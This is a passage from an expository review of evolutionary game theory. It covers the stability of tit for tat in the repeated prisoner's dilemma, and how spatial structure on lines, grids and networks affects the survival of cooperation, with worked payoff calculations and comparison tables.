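Collective stability only requires that no newcomer do better than the natives, so a newcomer may do equally well. In a population of tit for tat players, someone who always cooperates scores 30 points at w = 0.9, the same as everyone else. Selection neither favours nor removes such players, so their numbers drift up or down by chance.

Drift matters because unconditional cooperators don't retaliate. A defector scores 50 against one of them and 14 against tit for tat. If unconditional cooperators make up a share c of the population and tit for tat players the rest, a defector averages 14 + 36c. This exceeds the 30 that the other players score with each other once c is above 4/9. Always defect can then invade, although it cannot invade a population made up only of tit for tat players.

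Drift takes much longer to reach that point in a large population. Suppose that the number of unconditional cooperators changes by one at a time and is as likely to rise as to fall. In a population of 20, the descendants of one such player reach the required nine before dying out in one case out of nine. In a population of 1,000 they must reach 445, which happens in one case out of 445. The steady arrival of a few defectors also helps to hold drift back, since tit for tat scores 9 against them and always cooperate scores nothing.

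Maynard Smith's own concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy, deals with ties. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, give its two conditions. No newcomer may outscore the natives, and if a newcomer ties with them, the natives must score more against it than it scores against its own kind. Tit for tat fails the second condition because it and always cooperate score 30 whether they meet each other or their own kind. Tit for tat is therefore a counterexample to Axelrod's claim, in a note to his book, that collective and evolutionary stability are equivalent for nice strategies.

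Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argue that no strategy without random choices, including tit for tat, can be evolutionarily stable, and that this casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions. Their argument adds a third strategy that stays rare but keeps reappearing through mutation. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, gives suspicious tit for tat as an example of such a strategy. It defects in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

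At w = 0.9, tit for tat scores about 23.7 against suspicious tit for tat, because the two fall into alternating retaliation. Tit for two tats scores 27, because it overlooks the opening defection and both players cooperate from then on. Tit for tat and tit for two tats score the same against each other and against their own kind, so the presence of a few suspicious tit for tat players gives tit for two tats the advantage, and it can gradually replace tit for tat without needing luck.

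Drift can also undermine defection. In a population that always defects, suspicious tit for tat defects in every round and so scores the same as everyone else. Once drift has raised its share above about 7 per cent, a single tit for tat player does better than the defectors, since it scores 23.7 against suspicious tit for tat and 9 against always defect, and cooperation can begin without a cluster of cooperators.

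García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call such a route an indirect invasion, in which a harmless new strategy lets another invade that could not have done so alone. They report that when games are long enough, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can be invaded this way. A population should therefore cycle between cooperation and defection, and the time it spends in each depends heavily on which mutations happen to arise. Such cycles had already appeared in an evolutionary simulation by Axelrod, in which 20 strategies with a memory of three moves competed for 50 to 150 generations.

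García and Traulsen simulated 20 players who could use tit for tat, always cooperate or always defect. The population spent much of its time in a cooperative mixture of the first two, until drift let defectors in. Average cooperation fell when the researchers added the other strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move, so a model with just these three strategies slightly overstates how well reciprocity does.

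Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, conclude that part of Axelrod's evolutionary story is false but that his main intuition is right. Retaliatory, conditionally cooperative strategies have an advantage because they can stabilise a population with a smaller share of it than other strategies need. In the example at w = 0.9, tit for tat needs just over 1/17 of the population to resist always defect, while always defect needs more than 16/17 to resist tit for tat.

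The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* compares the definitions in this dispute. All of them require that no newcomer outscore the natives, but they differ on how to treat a newcomer that ties. The last column applies each definition to tit for tat with w above 2/3.

| Definition | Extra condition if a newcomer ties | Does tit for tat meet it? |
|---|---|---|
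| Axelrod | None | Yes |
| Bendor and Swistak | Natives score at least as much against the newcomer as it scores against its own kind | Yes |
| Maynard Smith | Natives score more against the newcomer than it scores against its own kind | No, because of always cooperate |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum | Natives score at least as much as the newcomer against every third strategy | No, because of tit for two tats |

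Errors change the result again, since they break some of these ties. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* proves that a strategy without random choices can be evolutionarily stable if players sometimes make mistakes. The strategy must be the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves, including sequences that only a mistake could produce. Tit for tat does not meet this condition. If its partner defects by accident, retaliating leads to alternating defections worth 26.3 points at w = 0.9, while overlooking the mistake would restore cooperation worth 30. Leimar and McNamara name two strategies that can be evolutionarily stable when players make mistakes. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move that scored well and changes one that scored badly, and contrite tit for tat is a variant of Axelrod's winner.

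### Where the clusters come from

The outcome of these disputes does not affect the cluster argument, but the argument does depend on p, which Axelrod does not derive. He acknowledges that newcomers would rarely meet one another under random pairing. If everyone meets everyone, p is no larger than the newcomers' share of the population, which is close to zero at the start.

His examples suggest how circumstances outside the model might bring cooperators together and so raise p. Business students trained to reciprocate might join firms that often deal with each other. In the early US Congress, representatives who lodged in the same Washington boarding houses may have formed the first clusters of cooperation.

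Letting players choose their partners could bring cooperators together, but it can also help defectors. In the model from the 2025 paper *Repeated games with partner choice*, cooperators stay with other cooperators and leave defectors, so when defectors are common, cooperators looking for a new partner mostly find each other. Brembs describes an earlier model with the opposite result, in which a mobile defector exploits one partner, leaves when that partner stops cooperating and looks for another. If it can find new partners quickly, reciprocators cannot keep it out.

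Clusters may also form when players stay in one place. If players meet only their neighbours and new strategies spread from one neighbour to the next, players who use the same strategy end up side by side.

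## Cooperation from clustering alone: grid players without memory

Axelrod's cluster argument depended on p, the share of newcomers' meetings that are with each other, which he took as given. On a grid, we can count it. If every player has eight neighbours and a straight border separates cooperators from defectors, a cooperator at the border has five cooperators and three defectors around it, while the defector opposite has three cooperators and five defectors. In 1992 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the ecologist Robert May showed that this difference can sustain cooperation among players who have no memory and cannot retaliate.

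Their model has only two strategies, always cooperate and always defect, and neighbours play each other once per generation. A cooperator scores R = 1 against another cooperator, and a defector scores T = b against a cooperator, where b is greater than 1. Anyone who meets a defector scores nothing (P = S = 0). Each player also plays against itself, which makes sense if a cell holds a family or some other group. All the players then update at once by imitating the best.

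Cooperation would die out in a well-mixed population because defectors always earn, on average, b times as much as cooperators. It also dies out under Axelrod's payoffs when players meet only once.

### Counting the scores

A cooperator's score is the number of cooperators in the three-by-three square centered on it, including itself. A cooperator whose eight neighbors all cooperate therefore scores nine points.

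Suppose one defector appears in such a region. It scores 8b. Its eight neighbours have each lost a partner and score 8, but each also touches a cooperator further out that still scores 9. The neighbours copy the defector only if 8b is more than 9, which means b must exceed 1.125. If b is smaller, the defector does not spread. Cooperators can never remove a lone defector under these rules, because its score of 8b is higher than any neighbour's 8.

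Once b exceeds 1.125, the defector spreads into a three-by-three block, and its own score falls to zero because all its neighbours are now defectors. The defectors in the middle of each side touch three cooperators and score 3b, and those at the corners touch five and score 5b. Every cooperator bordering the block still has a neighbour with 9 points, so the block grows only if 5b > 9, that is, if b > 1.8.

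For smaller b, the new defectors score low enough to switch back to cooperation. At b = 1.3 the best of them scores 6.5 and is next to cooperators that score 7 or 8, so the block flickers between nine cells and one. Between 1.4 and 1.6 it shrinks from nine cells to a cross of five and then to one, and between 1.6 and 1.8 it stays at nine. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, works out the same sequence for a version without self-play, where each threshold in b is 0.2 lower. Szabó and Fáth take the flickering block as a demonstration that copying can itself stop defection from spreading.

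A straight front of cooperators advances if b is below 2, because a cooperator on the front scores 6 (from five neighbours and itself) and the defector opposite scores 3b. A two-by-two block of cooperators also grows if b is below 2, because each member scores 4 and a defector beside the block touches at most two of them, so it scores at most 2b. A single cooperator disappears at once, because it scores only 1, from playing itself, while its neighbours score b, which is higher.

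Blocks of defectors therefore grow when b is above 1.8 and blocks of cooperators grow when b is below 2, so both can grow between those values. With b = 1.9, a single defector in a large field of cooperators becomes 9 defectors in the first generation and 25 in the second. The corner defectors of this block score 9.5 and convert the cooperators they touch. The defector in the middle of each side no longer touches a corner. It scores 5.7, less than the 6 of a neighbouring cooperator, so it switches. The third generation has 41 defectors, with a gap two cells deep in the middle of each side. The defectors on either side of each gap touch five cooperators, so they also score 9.5 and close it, and the fourth generation is a solid square of 81.

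The process repeats on a larger scale. May reports in *Necessity and Chance*, the outline of a 1994 lecture, that the outer edge is a complete square whenever the generation number is a power of 2. Between these generations, the corners grow outward and the sides break up. He compares the resulting symmetrical, intricate patterns to lace doilies and Persian carpets. He says they have no direct biological meaning, since any irregularity in the starting arrangement or the rules destroys them.

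### A pattern that does not settle

A random starting arrangement gives irregular patterns instead. With b between 1.8 and 2, clusters of cooperators expand, collide, break up and form again, while their overall share barely moves. According to May, this share fluctuates around 0.318 for almost all starting proportions and arrangements. One of his runs, on a 400 by 400 grid, began with 60 per cent cooperators. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests b = 1.85 and 90 per cent cooperators for readers who want to replicate the result.

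The figure comes from simulations, but May also has a rough way to calculate it from the square that grows out of a single defector. Suppose the square is complete and 2t + 1 cells wide. After i more generations its corners have moved out by i cells and its sides have worn away by about as much. In effect, he lets cooperators hold a strip on each side that is 2i cells deep and 2t + 1 − 2i cells long, inside an outline now 2t + 1 + 2i cells wide. For a large square, writing s for i/t, the cooperators' share of the area is

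4s(1 − s)/(1 + s)².

This is zero when the square is complete (s = 0), rises to one half at s = 1/3, and falls back to zero when the square has doubled in size (s = 1). Its average over the whole cycle is 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.318.

The estimate fits the symmetrical patterns better than May expected. It also fits the irregular ones, and he says he does not know why. The simulations support the number well, but nobody in this literature offers a proof.

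It is also specific to one version of the model. Without self-play, each cooperator loses the point it earned from itself, and the range of b in which both cooperators and defectors spread narrows to between 1.6 and about 1.67. Nowak puts the cooperators' share in that range at about 0.30. With four neighbours and no self-play, the range runs from 4/3 to 3/2. On a hexagonal grid, cooperators and defectors still coexist for some values of b, but he found no range in which the pattern keeps changing.

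May and Nowak call the shifting pattern spatial chaos. On a finite grid the pattern must eventually start repeating itself, because the rules are deterministic and the number of possible arrangements is finite. Nowak notes that this may take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

Outside that range of b, the grid settles down and the outcome depends heavily on how it started. Szabó and Fáth show this for the version without self-play, using a grid of a million cells and ten runs for each starting share of cooperators. At b = 1.65, inside the range, the final share of cooperators was almost the same whatever the starting share. At b = 1.35, it varied with the starting share, and when that share was low it also varied widely from run to run.

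At low b, cooperators occupy most of the grid and defectors survive as isolated cells or thin lines. As b rises, the lines join into a network. In Nowak's simulations, also without self-play, the network pulsates at b = 1.35, its lines changing between one and three cells thick. At 1.55 it is irregular but fixed. By 1.70, defectors occupy most of the grid, with a few motionless clusters of cooperators among them.

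Cooperation can also spread from a small group of cooperators. For b between 3/2 and 5/3 in the same version, Nowak describes a "walker", a group of ten cooperators that moves across a field of defectors without growing. Two walkers that collide can set off an expansion of cooperation in all directions. A square of nine cooperators can do this on its own.

With self-play, cooperators stop advancing once b exceeds 2, but a solid block of them at least three cells by three can hold its ground until b reaches 3. Each player on the block's edge touches a cooperator inside it that scores 9, while a defector outside a straight side scores only 3b. Above 3, the defectors win there too. The number of such blocks in a random start depends on the initial share of cooperators, and Szabó and Fáth point out that the chance of finding compact groups falls very quickly as that share drops. When b is between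 2 and 3, cooperation therefore survives only if the start happens to contain such a block.

### Cooperation with nobody to punish defectors

Axelrod's reciprocators needed a memory, the ability to recognise a partner, and a large enough chance of meeting again. Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, say that Axelrod saw territory mainly as a way to stop defectors from escaping retribution. The players in the 1992 model never respond to what a neighbour did. A defector still suffers, because its high score turns its victims into defectors, leaving it fewer cooperators to exploit. Clusters of cooperators gain because the players they convert become partners.

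This means the theory might apply to more kinds of creatures and things. May argues that few real organisms can remember past encounters and also have a good chance of meeting the same partners again, and he suggests that spatial structure might matter for cooperation among molecules and cells as well as animals. His suggestion goes beyond the model, which shows only that such a mechanism is possible.

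The result is also weaker than Axelrod's proof that tit for tat can keep out any single newcomer when w is large enough. Here a lone defector always survives, and when b is between 1.8 and 2 its descendants end up occupying about two-thirds of the grid. Cooperators still persist alongside the defectors, whereas in a well-mixed population playing the same game they would die out.

On a grid, only scores near a border between cooperators and defectors convert anyone, so the strategy with the higher average score can still lose ground. In a well-mixed population under Axelrod's proportional rule, that strategy always gains. Nowak and Sigmund report that for certain payoffs cooperators on a grid die out even though they score more than defectors on average. Most defectors in such a population sit among other defectors and earn almost nothing, but the few who touch cooperators score highest, and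 their neighbours copy them.

### Mapping the payoffs

Nowak and May found most of their results by trying out values of b. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002), set out to derive the thresholds for a wider set of payoffs. They gave each player four neighbours and no game against itself, fixed R at 3 and S at 0, and let T range from 3 to 6 and P from 0 to 3. A player can then have only ten possible scores, one for each combination of its strategy and its number of cooperating neighbours. The order of those scores determines which cells can convert which, and therefore how a border between cooperators and defectors moves.

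They found five regimes, labelled them A to E, and checked the first three with simulations on a grid of 40 by 40 cells.

| Regime | Payoffs with R = 3, S = 0 | Nine cooperators in a block, all others defecting | Random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | for example T = 3.5, P = 0.5 | Grow to about half the grid and stop | Cooperators become the majority, in large domains |
| B | for example T = 3.9, P = 0.5 | Grow, split and keep changing | Cooperators remain a minority in shifting clusters |
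| C | for example T = 4.5, P = 1 | Grow to 13 and stop | Cooperators survive in a few small clusters |
| D | mainly T + P above 6, with T + 3P below 12 | Die out | Cooperators die out |
| E | T + 3P above 12 | Die out | Cooperators die out |

Regime B is the four-neighbour counterpart of the ever-changing pattern that Nowak and May found. It differs from regime A in one payoff comparison, between a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours and a defector with three. In A the cooperator scores more, so the cooperators behind the border hold it in place. In B the defector scores more and can break into the cooperators' territory, while cooperators still advance elsewhere.

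The growth from 9 to 13 cooperators in regime C shows how a cluster can stall. With T = 4.5 and P = 1, a cooperator in the middle of one side of the block has three cooperating neighbours and scores 9, while the defector facing it scores 7.5, so that defector switches. A defector facing a corner of the block also scores 7.5, but its cooperating neighbour has only 6, so it keeps defecting. Four cells therefore join the cluster, one on each side. The defectors facing the corners now each touch two cooperators and score 11, more than any neighbouring cooperator, so the cluster stops growing.

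In regime D, two blocks separated by a perfectly straight border can coexist, but any other arrangement ends with defectors everywhere. When Schweitzer and colleagues set P = S = 0 in their conditions, regimes D and E disappear, and b alone decides between A (up to 4/3), B (up to 3/2) and C (up to 2). This confirms by calculation what Nowak and May had found by simulation. It also shows that choosing P = S excluded both regimes in which cooperators lose everything.

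Schweitzer and colleagues also tried a larger game, in which each player takes part in its neighbours' groups as well as its own and so meets some players two cells away. With the regime A payoffs, the block of nine cooperators grew to 95 per cent of the grid, compared with 52 per cent in the original game. From a random start, cooperators nearly vanished in the first three generations, then recovered to a similar level. The larger neighbourhood raised both the final share of cooperators and their risk of dying out early.

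Pereira, Martinez and Espíndola (2007), in *Exhaustive exploration of Prisoner's Dilemma parameter space in one-dimensional cellular automata*, simulated 1,000 players on a line instead of a grid, using Nowak and May's payoffs. They varied b from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.01, the starting share of cooperators in steps of 0.1, and the number of neighbours, and averaged 1,000 runs for each combination.

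The outcome depended heavily on the starting share of cooperators. This table gives the smallest starting share from which they ended up in the majority. A value of 1.0 means they did so only if there were no defectors at the start.

| | b = 1.2 | b = 1.4 | b = 1.6 | b = 1.8 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight neighbours | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Eight neighbours and self-play | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

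Self-play can more than halve the share of cooperators needed at the start. Its effect shrinks as neighbours are added, as expected, because a single extra point counts for less in a larger total. With about twenty neighbours, the results with and without self-play look much alike.

*Prisoner's Dilemma in One-Dimensional Cellular Automata* (2007), by the same three physicists, follows individual players through time. In the first generation the share of cooperators collapses, because defectors scattered among them score highest and everyone nearby copies them. The new defectors are then next to each other with nobody to exploit, and the surviving clusters of cooperators spread again. The borders between the regimes fall at the same values of b as on the square grid, 9/5 and 2 with self-play and 8/5 and 5/3 without it. Between those values, the line has no constant share of cooperators like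 the square grid's 0.318. A small change in the starting arrangement can decide whether cooperators or defectors end up in the majority.

Other researchers tried less regular layouts than the square grid. Nowak describes players scattered at random over a plane, each playing everyone within a fixed distance. Cooperators survive as long as that distance is not too great, and the patterns are more static than on a square grid. Szabó and Fáth report a study that left some cells of a four-neighbour grid empty. The share of cooperators rose until about 5 per cent of the cells were missing, because defection cannot spread across the gaps. Cooperators therefore do not need a perfect lattice to persist, although critics soon objected that they might need everyone to switch strategies at the same moment.

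### The missing cost of being exploited

A more basic problem is that Nowak and May's payoffs do not form a true prisoner's dilemma, which requires S to be below P. Any prisoner's dilemma can be rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, because subtracting the same amount from all four payoffs, or dividing them all by the same positive number, does not change who outscores whom when everyone plays the same number of games. Of the remaining two payoffs, Nowak and May varied T but set S to zero, so a player who cooperates with a defector does no worse than one who defects in return. Nowak and Sigmund place this game on the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

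May says that a small positive P, well below 1, changes none of the findings qualitatively, and Szabó and Fáth report the same for an S slightly below zero. These changes must be small. According to EvoLudo, a collection of interactive tutorials by Christoph Hauert, defectors in games rescaled this way usually take over on grids when S is below zero, just as they do in well-mixed populations. The exceptions have a small T and an S close to zero.

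Axelrod's payoffs are far from that corner. Rescaled, his 5, 3, 1 and 0 become T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5. This combines the largest temptation Nowak and May usually considered with a substantial loss for the exploited player. On a straight front with eight neighbours and no self-play, a cooperator with the original payoffs scores 5 × 3 = 15 and the defector opposite scores 3 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 20, so the cooperators cannot advance.

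With four neighbours, the contest between cooperators and defectors is closer. Nowak and Sigmund describe a map of the game by Kristian Lindgren and Mats Nordahl, who set R at 1 and S at 0 and found that defectors take over whenever T + P is more than 2. Axelrod's payoffs, divided by 3, fall exactly on that line, since T + P = 5/3 + 1/3 = 2. Schweitzer and colleagues find the same line, T + P = 6 in their units, between their regimes C and D. On it, a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 12 points, as many as a cooperator whose four neighbours all cooperate. They report that cooperators die out from a random start with Axelrod's payoffs, so clustering alone is not enough to sustain cooperation when players who cannot retaliate play his game once per generation.

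## Tit for tat against defectors on a grid

Under Axelrod's payoffs, unconditional cooperators die out on a four-neighbour grid, and a lone reciprocator fails to spread in a large well-mixed population. A reciprocator on a grid might avoid both outcomes, because it can retaliate and its copies stay next to it. Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa (1997), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population*, tested this idea with the same payoffs and two strategies, tit for tat and always defect.

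### A line of 500 players

Their simplest grid is a line of 500 cells whose ends join up, so each player has two neighbours. Each player plays the repeated game with both, and a higher total score lowers its risk of dying at any moment but has no other effect. When a player dies, a copy of one of its two neighbours, picked at random, immediately takes over the cell. Deaths happen one at a time, so the updating is asynchronous. For human societies, Nakamaru and colleagues suggest reading a death as a player switching to the strategy of a random neighbour.

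The death rate is e^(−a × score), with a = 0.2(1 − w). The factor 1 − w keeps the rates comparable, since total scores grow as games get longer.

The simulations began with tit for tat in 10 to 90 per cent of the cells, scattered at random, and ran until one strategy occupied the whole line. Long stretches of cells with the same strategy formed quickly. From every starting mix, always defect then won if w was below 0.6, and tit for tat won if w was above 0.6.

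The figure of 0.6 comes from what happens where two runs meet. Inside a run, a player who dies has two neighbours with its own strategy, so nothing changes. Only the borders can move. The tit for tat player at a border has one partner of each kind and scores

R/(1 − w) + S + wP/(1 − w),

while the defector facing it scores

T + wP/(1 − w) + P/(1 − w).

Whichever scores less tends to die sooner and lose ground. The scores are equal when

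w = (T − S − R + P)/(T − S),

which is 3/5 with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| w | Score of tit for tat at the border | Score of the defector at the border | Chance that a single tit for tat player's descendants survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 19 | 14 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 39 | 24 | 19% |

A border player has one neighbour of each kind, so it meets the same mix as in a well-mixed population split evenly between the two strategies. The strategy that does better from an even split therefore has the advantage on the line, whatever the starting share, although the starting share does matter in a well-mixed population whenever w is above 1/2.

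A lone reciprocator is still more likely to die than to spread, because at w = 0.8 it scores 8 points while the defectors on either side score 14 each. But if one of those defectors dies first, there is an even chance that a copy of the reciprocator fills the gap. The two reciprocators then score 19 each while the defectors next to them score 14, so they become more likely to spread than to die.

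Nakamaru and colleagues calculate the chance of success by treating the length of the run as a random walk that goes up or down one step at a time. Let t₀ be the death rate of a lone tit for tat player, t₁ that of one at the end of a run, and d₁ that of the defector at the border. If d₁ is greater than t₁, the run survives with probability

(d₁ − t₁)/(t₀ + d₁ − t₁),

and otherwise it eventually disappears. The last column of the table gives the results, and simulations agreed with the formula. For comparison, a newcomer whose score made no difference would take over a line of 500 one time in 500. If lone reciprocators keep turning up, one of them will sooner or later take the line. In a large well-mixed population that cannot happen.

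### Pair approximation

The border argument works because borders on a line are simple, so Nakamaru and colleagues needed a more general method for other grids. The crudest one, mean-field approximation, assumes that a player's neighbours are a random sample of the population. For the line, it wrongly predicts that tit for tat needs w above 7/9 (about 0.78) and that the starting mix matters.

Pair approximation tracks the share of tit for tat players in the population and the chance that a tit for tat player's neighbour also uses tit for tat, which measures clustering. Calculating how both change over time requires the frequency of each group of three neighbours, such as a tit for tat player with a defector on its left and a tit for tat player on its right. The method estimates these frequencies by assuming that the strategies of the left and right players are independent given the middle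 player's strategy. The frequency of the example group is then the share of tit for tat players, times the chance that a neighbour of one is a defector, times the chance that a neighbour of one uses tit for tat. For the line, the resulting pair of equations gives a threshold of exactly 0.6 and no dependence on the starting state.

The same method supplies the quantity that Axelrod had to assume, the share p of a newcomer's meetings that are with its own kind. In a review of the mathematics, Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, give the result for the case where scores have only a slight effect on who replaces whom. If every player has k neighbours and a share x of the population cooperates, the chance that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates is

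(k − 2)x/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1).

When cooperators are very rare, x is close to zero, and the fraction of a cooperator's neighbours that also cooperate is close to 1/(k − 1). With four neighbours this is a third, simply because strategies spread from cell to cell. At w = 0.9, Axelrod's reciprocators needed one in 21 of their meetings to be with each other to outscore defectors.

According to Wang and colleagues, pair approximation assumes an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for every player, and no triangles, meaning that a player's neighbours are not neighbours of each other. A grid with eight neighbours per player has many triangles, so the method is less well justified there. Exact methods now exist for cases where score has only a weak effect, but the largest population they have been applied to in the literature has about 5,000 players, while a laptop can simulate 160,000.

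### How the grid helps defectors

Despite the clustering that grids produce, tit for tat needs a higher w to keep defectors out on a line than in a well-mixed population. When tit for tat is common and always defect is its only rival, the threshold is 0.6 on a line and 0.5 in a well-mixed population.

When w = 0.55, a single defector on a line of reciprocators scores 12.4, while a reciprocator far away scores 13.3. In a well-mixed population, the defector would compete with players like that one, and defection would become rarer. On the line, it competes with the two neighbors it exploits. Each scores only 7.9 because one of its two partners defects, so its death rate is about 1.5 times the defector's. When one of these neighbors dies, a copy of the defector has an even chance of taking the cell.

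Nakamaru and colleagues call this an advantage of being spiteful. Harming a neighbour shortens its life, and the player who did the harm is next to the vacancy. They compare this to strains of *E. coli* that make a toxin, colicin, and are immune to it. These strains grow more slowly than sensitive ones, but the toxin harms nearby competitors.

To separate the effects of spite and clustering, they imagine two populations whose members constantly change places at random, so that no clusters can form. In the first, the reshuffling happens after a death but before anyone fills the gap, so harming a neighbour brings no special chance of taking its cell. Tit for tat then needs w above 0.5, as in any well-mixed population. In the second, a neighbour's copy fills the gap before the reshuffling. The mean-field approximation describes this case, and the threshold rises to 0.78 because of spite. On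 the actual line, where players keep their places, clustering lowers the threshold to 0.6, which is still above 0.5.

The penalty depends on which defector the reciprocators face. Nakamaru and colleagues tested only always defect, but a well-mixed population needs w of at least 2/3 to keep out players who alternate between defection and cooperation. On the line, a border between tit for tat and alternators is balanced when

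R/(1 − w) + (S + wT)/(1 − w²) = (T + wS)/(1 − w²) + (P + wR)/(1 − w²),

and this simplifies to the same threshold as before, 0.6 under Axelrod's payoffs. Against an alternator, then, tit for tat is better protected on the line than in a well-mixed population. The alternators that meet at their own side of the border waste every other round on mutual defection.

### Two dimensions

Nakamaru and colleagues also ran the model on square grids of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cells, with eight neighbours and wrapped edges. Spite matters less there because a reciprocator next to one defector still plays seven other games, so the defector hardly shortens its life. Even in the reshuffled population where neighbours fill the gaps, tit for tat needs only w above 0.58 with eight neighbours each.

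On the grid, unlike on the line, the starting mix mattered. Pair approximation predicts that always defect wins from any starting mix if w is below 0.49, that tit for tat wins from any starting mix if w is above 0.77, and that the outcome depends on the starting mix in between. The simulations broadly agreed. On the large grid at w = 0.6, tit for tat took over in all 50 runs when it started with 70 or 90 per cent of the cells, and always defect took over when tit for tat started with half or fewer. On the small grid, some runs with the same starting share could end differently by chance. Tit for tat could take over the grid from rarity once w was above about 0.7.

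| | Tit for tat keeps out rare defectors if w is above | Rare tit for tat players can take over if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | 0.5 | never |
| Line, two neighbours | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Square grid, eight neighbours (pair approximation) | 0.49 | 0.77 |

The square grid lies between the other two, as one would expect from the number of neighbours.

On an infinite grid, the outcome would not depend on the starting mix. Chance would produce a large region of tit for tat somewhere and a large region of defectors somewhere else, and the outcome would depend on which way the border between such regions moves. Pair approximation cannot detect this because it does not represent regions larger than a pair. Nakamaru and colleagues argue that a finite grid may still be the better model of a real population, and the approximation worked well for their finite grids.

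One strategy always took over the whole grid, whatever the grid's size. Nowak and May's ever-changing mixture of cooperators and defectors never appeared.

### When the score affects reproduction

In a 1998 follow-up, Nakamaru, Iwasa and H. Nogami studied a model in which score affects fertility. Every player is equally likely to die, and neighbours with higher scores are more likely to fill the empty cell. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007) report in *Direct Reciprocity on Graphs* that this version favoured cooperation more than the 1997 model.

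The border on the line shows why. Suppose each neighbour's chance of filling a gap is proportional to its score. If the reciprocator at the border dies, the defector beside it competes with the next reciprocator in, which it has never played. In the least promising case for cooperation, w = 0, each pair meets only once. The defector and the inner reciprocator then both score 6, so the defector wins the cell half the time. If the defector at the border dies instead, the reciprocator beside it scores 3 and the defector behind it scores 2, so the reciprocator wins 60 per cent of the time. On average the border moves in favour of cooperation even without repetition, and longer games increase the reciprocators' advantage. Defectors still harm their neighbours, but they no longer gain the vacancies this creates, and the threshold of 0.6 disappears.

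Ohtsuki and Nowak worked out how general the difference is. In their networks, every player has the same number of neighbours, at least three. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, so the payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. They assume a large population and scores that only slightly affect reproduction, and calculate how large b/c must be for reciprocators to succeed against always defect. In the table, "gap-filling" means that neighbours compete for the cell of a player who died at random, as in the fertility model. "Pushing out" means that high scorers reproduce more often and their offspring replace a random neighbour. All figures are for w = 0.5.

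| What reciprocators achieve | Well-mixed | Gap-filling, 3 neighbours | Gap-filling, 10 neighbours | Pushing out, 3 neighbours | Pushing out, 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They keep out rare defectors | 2 | 1.55 | 1.83 | 2.5 | 2.11 |
| A single one takes over more often than by pure chance | 4 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 3.25 | 3.73 |
| They gain ground whatever their share | never | 1.86 | 5.29 | 4 | 11 |

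Under gap-filling, the network helps reciprocators in every row, and it helps more when players have fewer neighbours. Under pushing out, it makes established reciprocators easier to invade and rare ones more likely to succeed, as Nakamaru and colleagues found on the line in 1997. Ohtsuki and Nowak explain this by noting that pushing out favours whichever strategy would do better in a population split evenly between the two. With w = 0.5, that strategy is tit for tat if b/c is above 3 and always defect if it is below 3.

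They did not analyse the case where score affects death. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* covers that case for networks in which everyone has the same total amount of interaction. If low scorers are more likely to die, a random neighbour fills the gap, and scores have only a slight effect, the network makes no difference to which strategy selection favours. In a large population, selection again favours the strategy that would score higher if the population were evenly split. Under Axelrod's payoffs, that is tit for tat when w is above 0.6 and always defect when w is below it, so the threshold found on the line also holds on these networks.

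All these differences shrink as games get longer, because retaliation then keeps out defectors mostly by itself and the layout matters little. At w = 0.9, reciprocators with three neighbours keep out defectors if b/c is above 1.08 under gap-filling and 1.17 under pushing out, compared with 1.11 in a well-mixed population.

### More strategies on more networks

Tit for tat and always defect are two of many possible rules. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, study competition among all the rules that respond to the other player's last move without using chance. Their results hold for any network. They use a form of gap-filling in which a random player copies a neighbour and is more likely to copy one with a high score. They count cooperation as successful when players cooperate more than half the time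 over the long run.

Their formula describes a network by one number, τ. When players meet only once, cooperation succeeds on most networks that can support it if b/c is above τ. When games go on for ever without errors, the threshold becomes

(5τ + 1)/(τ + 5).

On a network with τ = 10, repetition lowers the required b/c from 10 to 3.4, and the required ratio stays below 5 however large τ is. Longer games usually help, but for this family of rules repetition helps most when w is about 0.9.

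On some networks τ is negative, and selection in the single game favours spite, in which players lower their own scores to harm others. Repetition makes cooperation succeed if τ is below −5 and b/c is large enough, but only makes spite less likely to succeed if τ is between −5 and −1. Sun and colleagues assume that scores have a weak effect, so the formula is of little use for rules such as imitate the best.

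### Adding unconditional cooperators

In a well-mixed population, drift towards unconditional cooperators can let defectors invade. Champagne-Ruel, Zakaib-Bernier and Charbonneau (2024), in *Diffusion and pattern formation in spatial games*, put equal numbers of unconditional cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat players on a 128 by 128 grid. Each player plays 2,000 moves with each of its eight neighbours, then copies the highest-scoring neighbour if that neighbour scored more than it did. Players update in random order, and the simulation runs for 500 rounds of play and copying. With games this long, w is in effect far above any threshold in this section.

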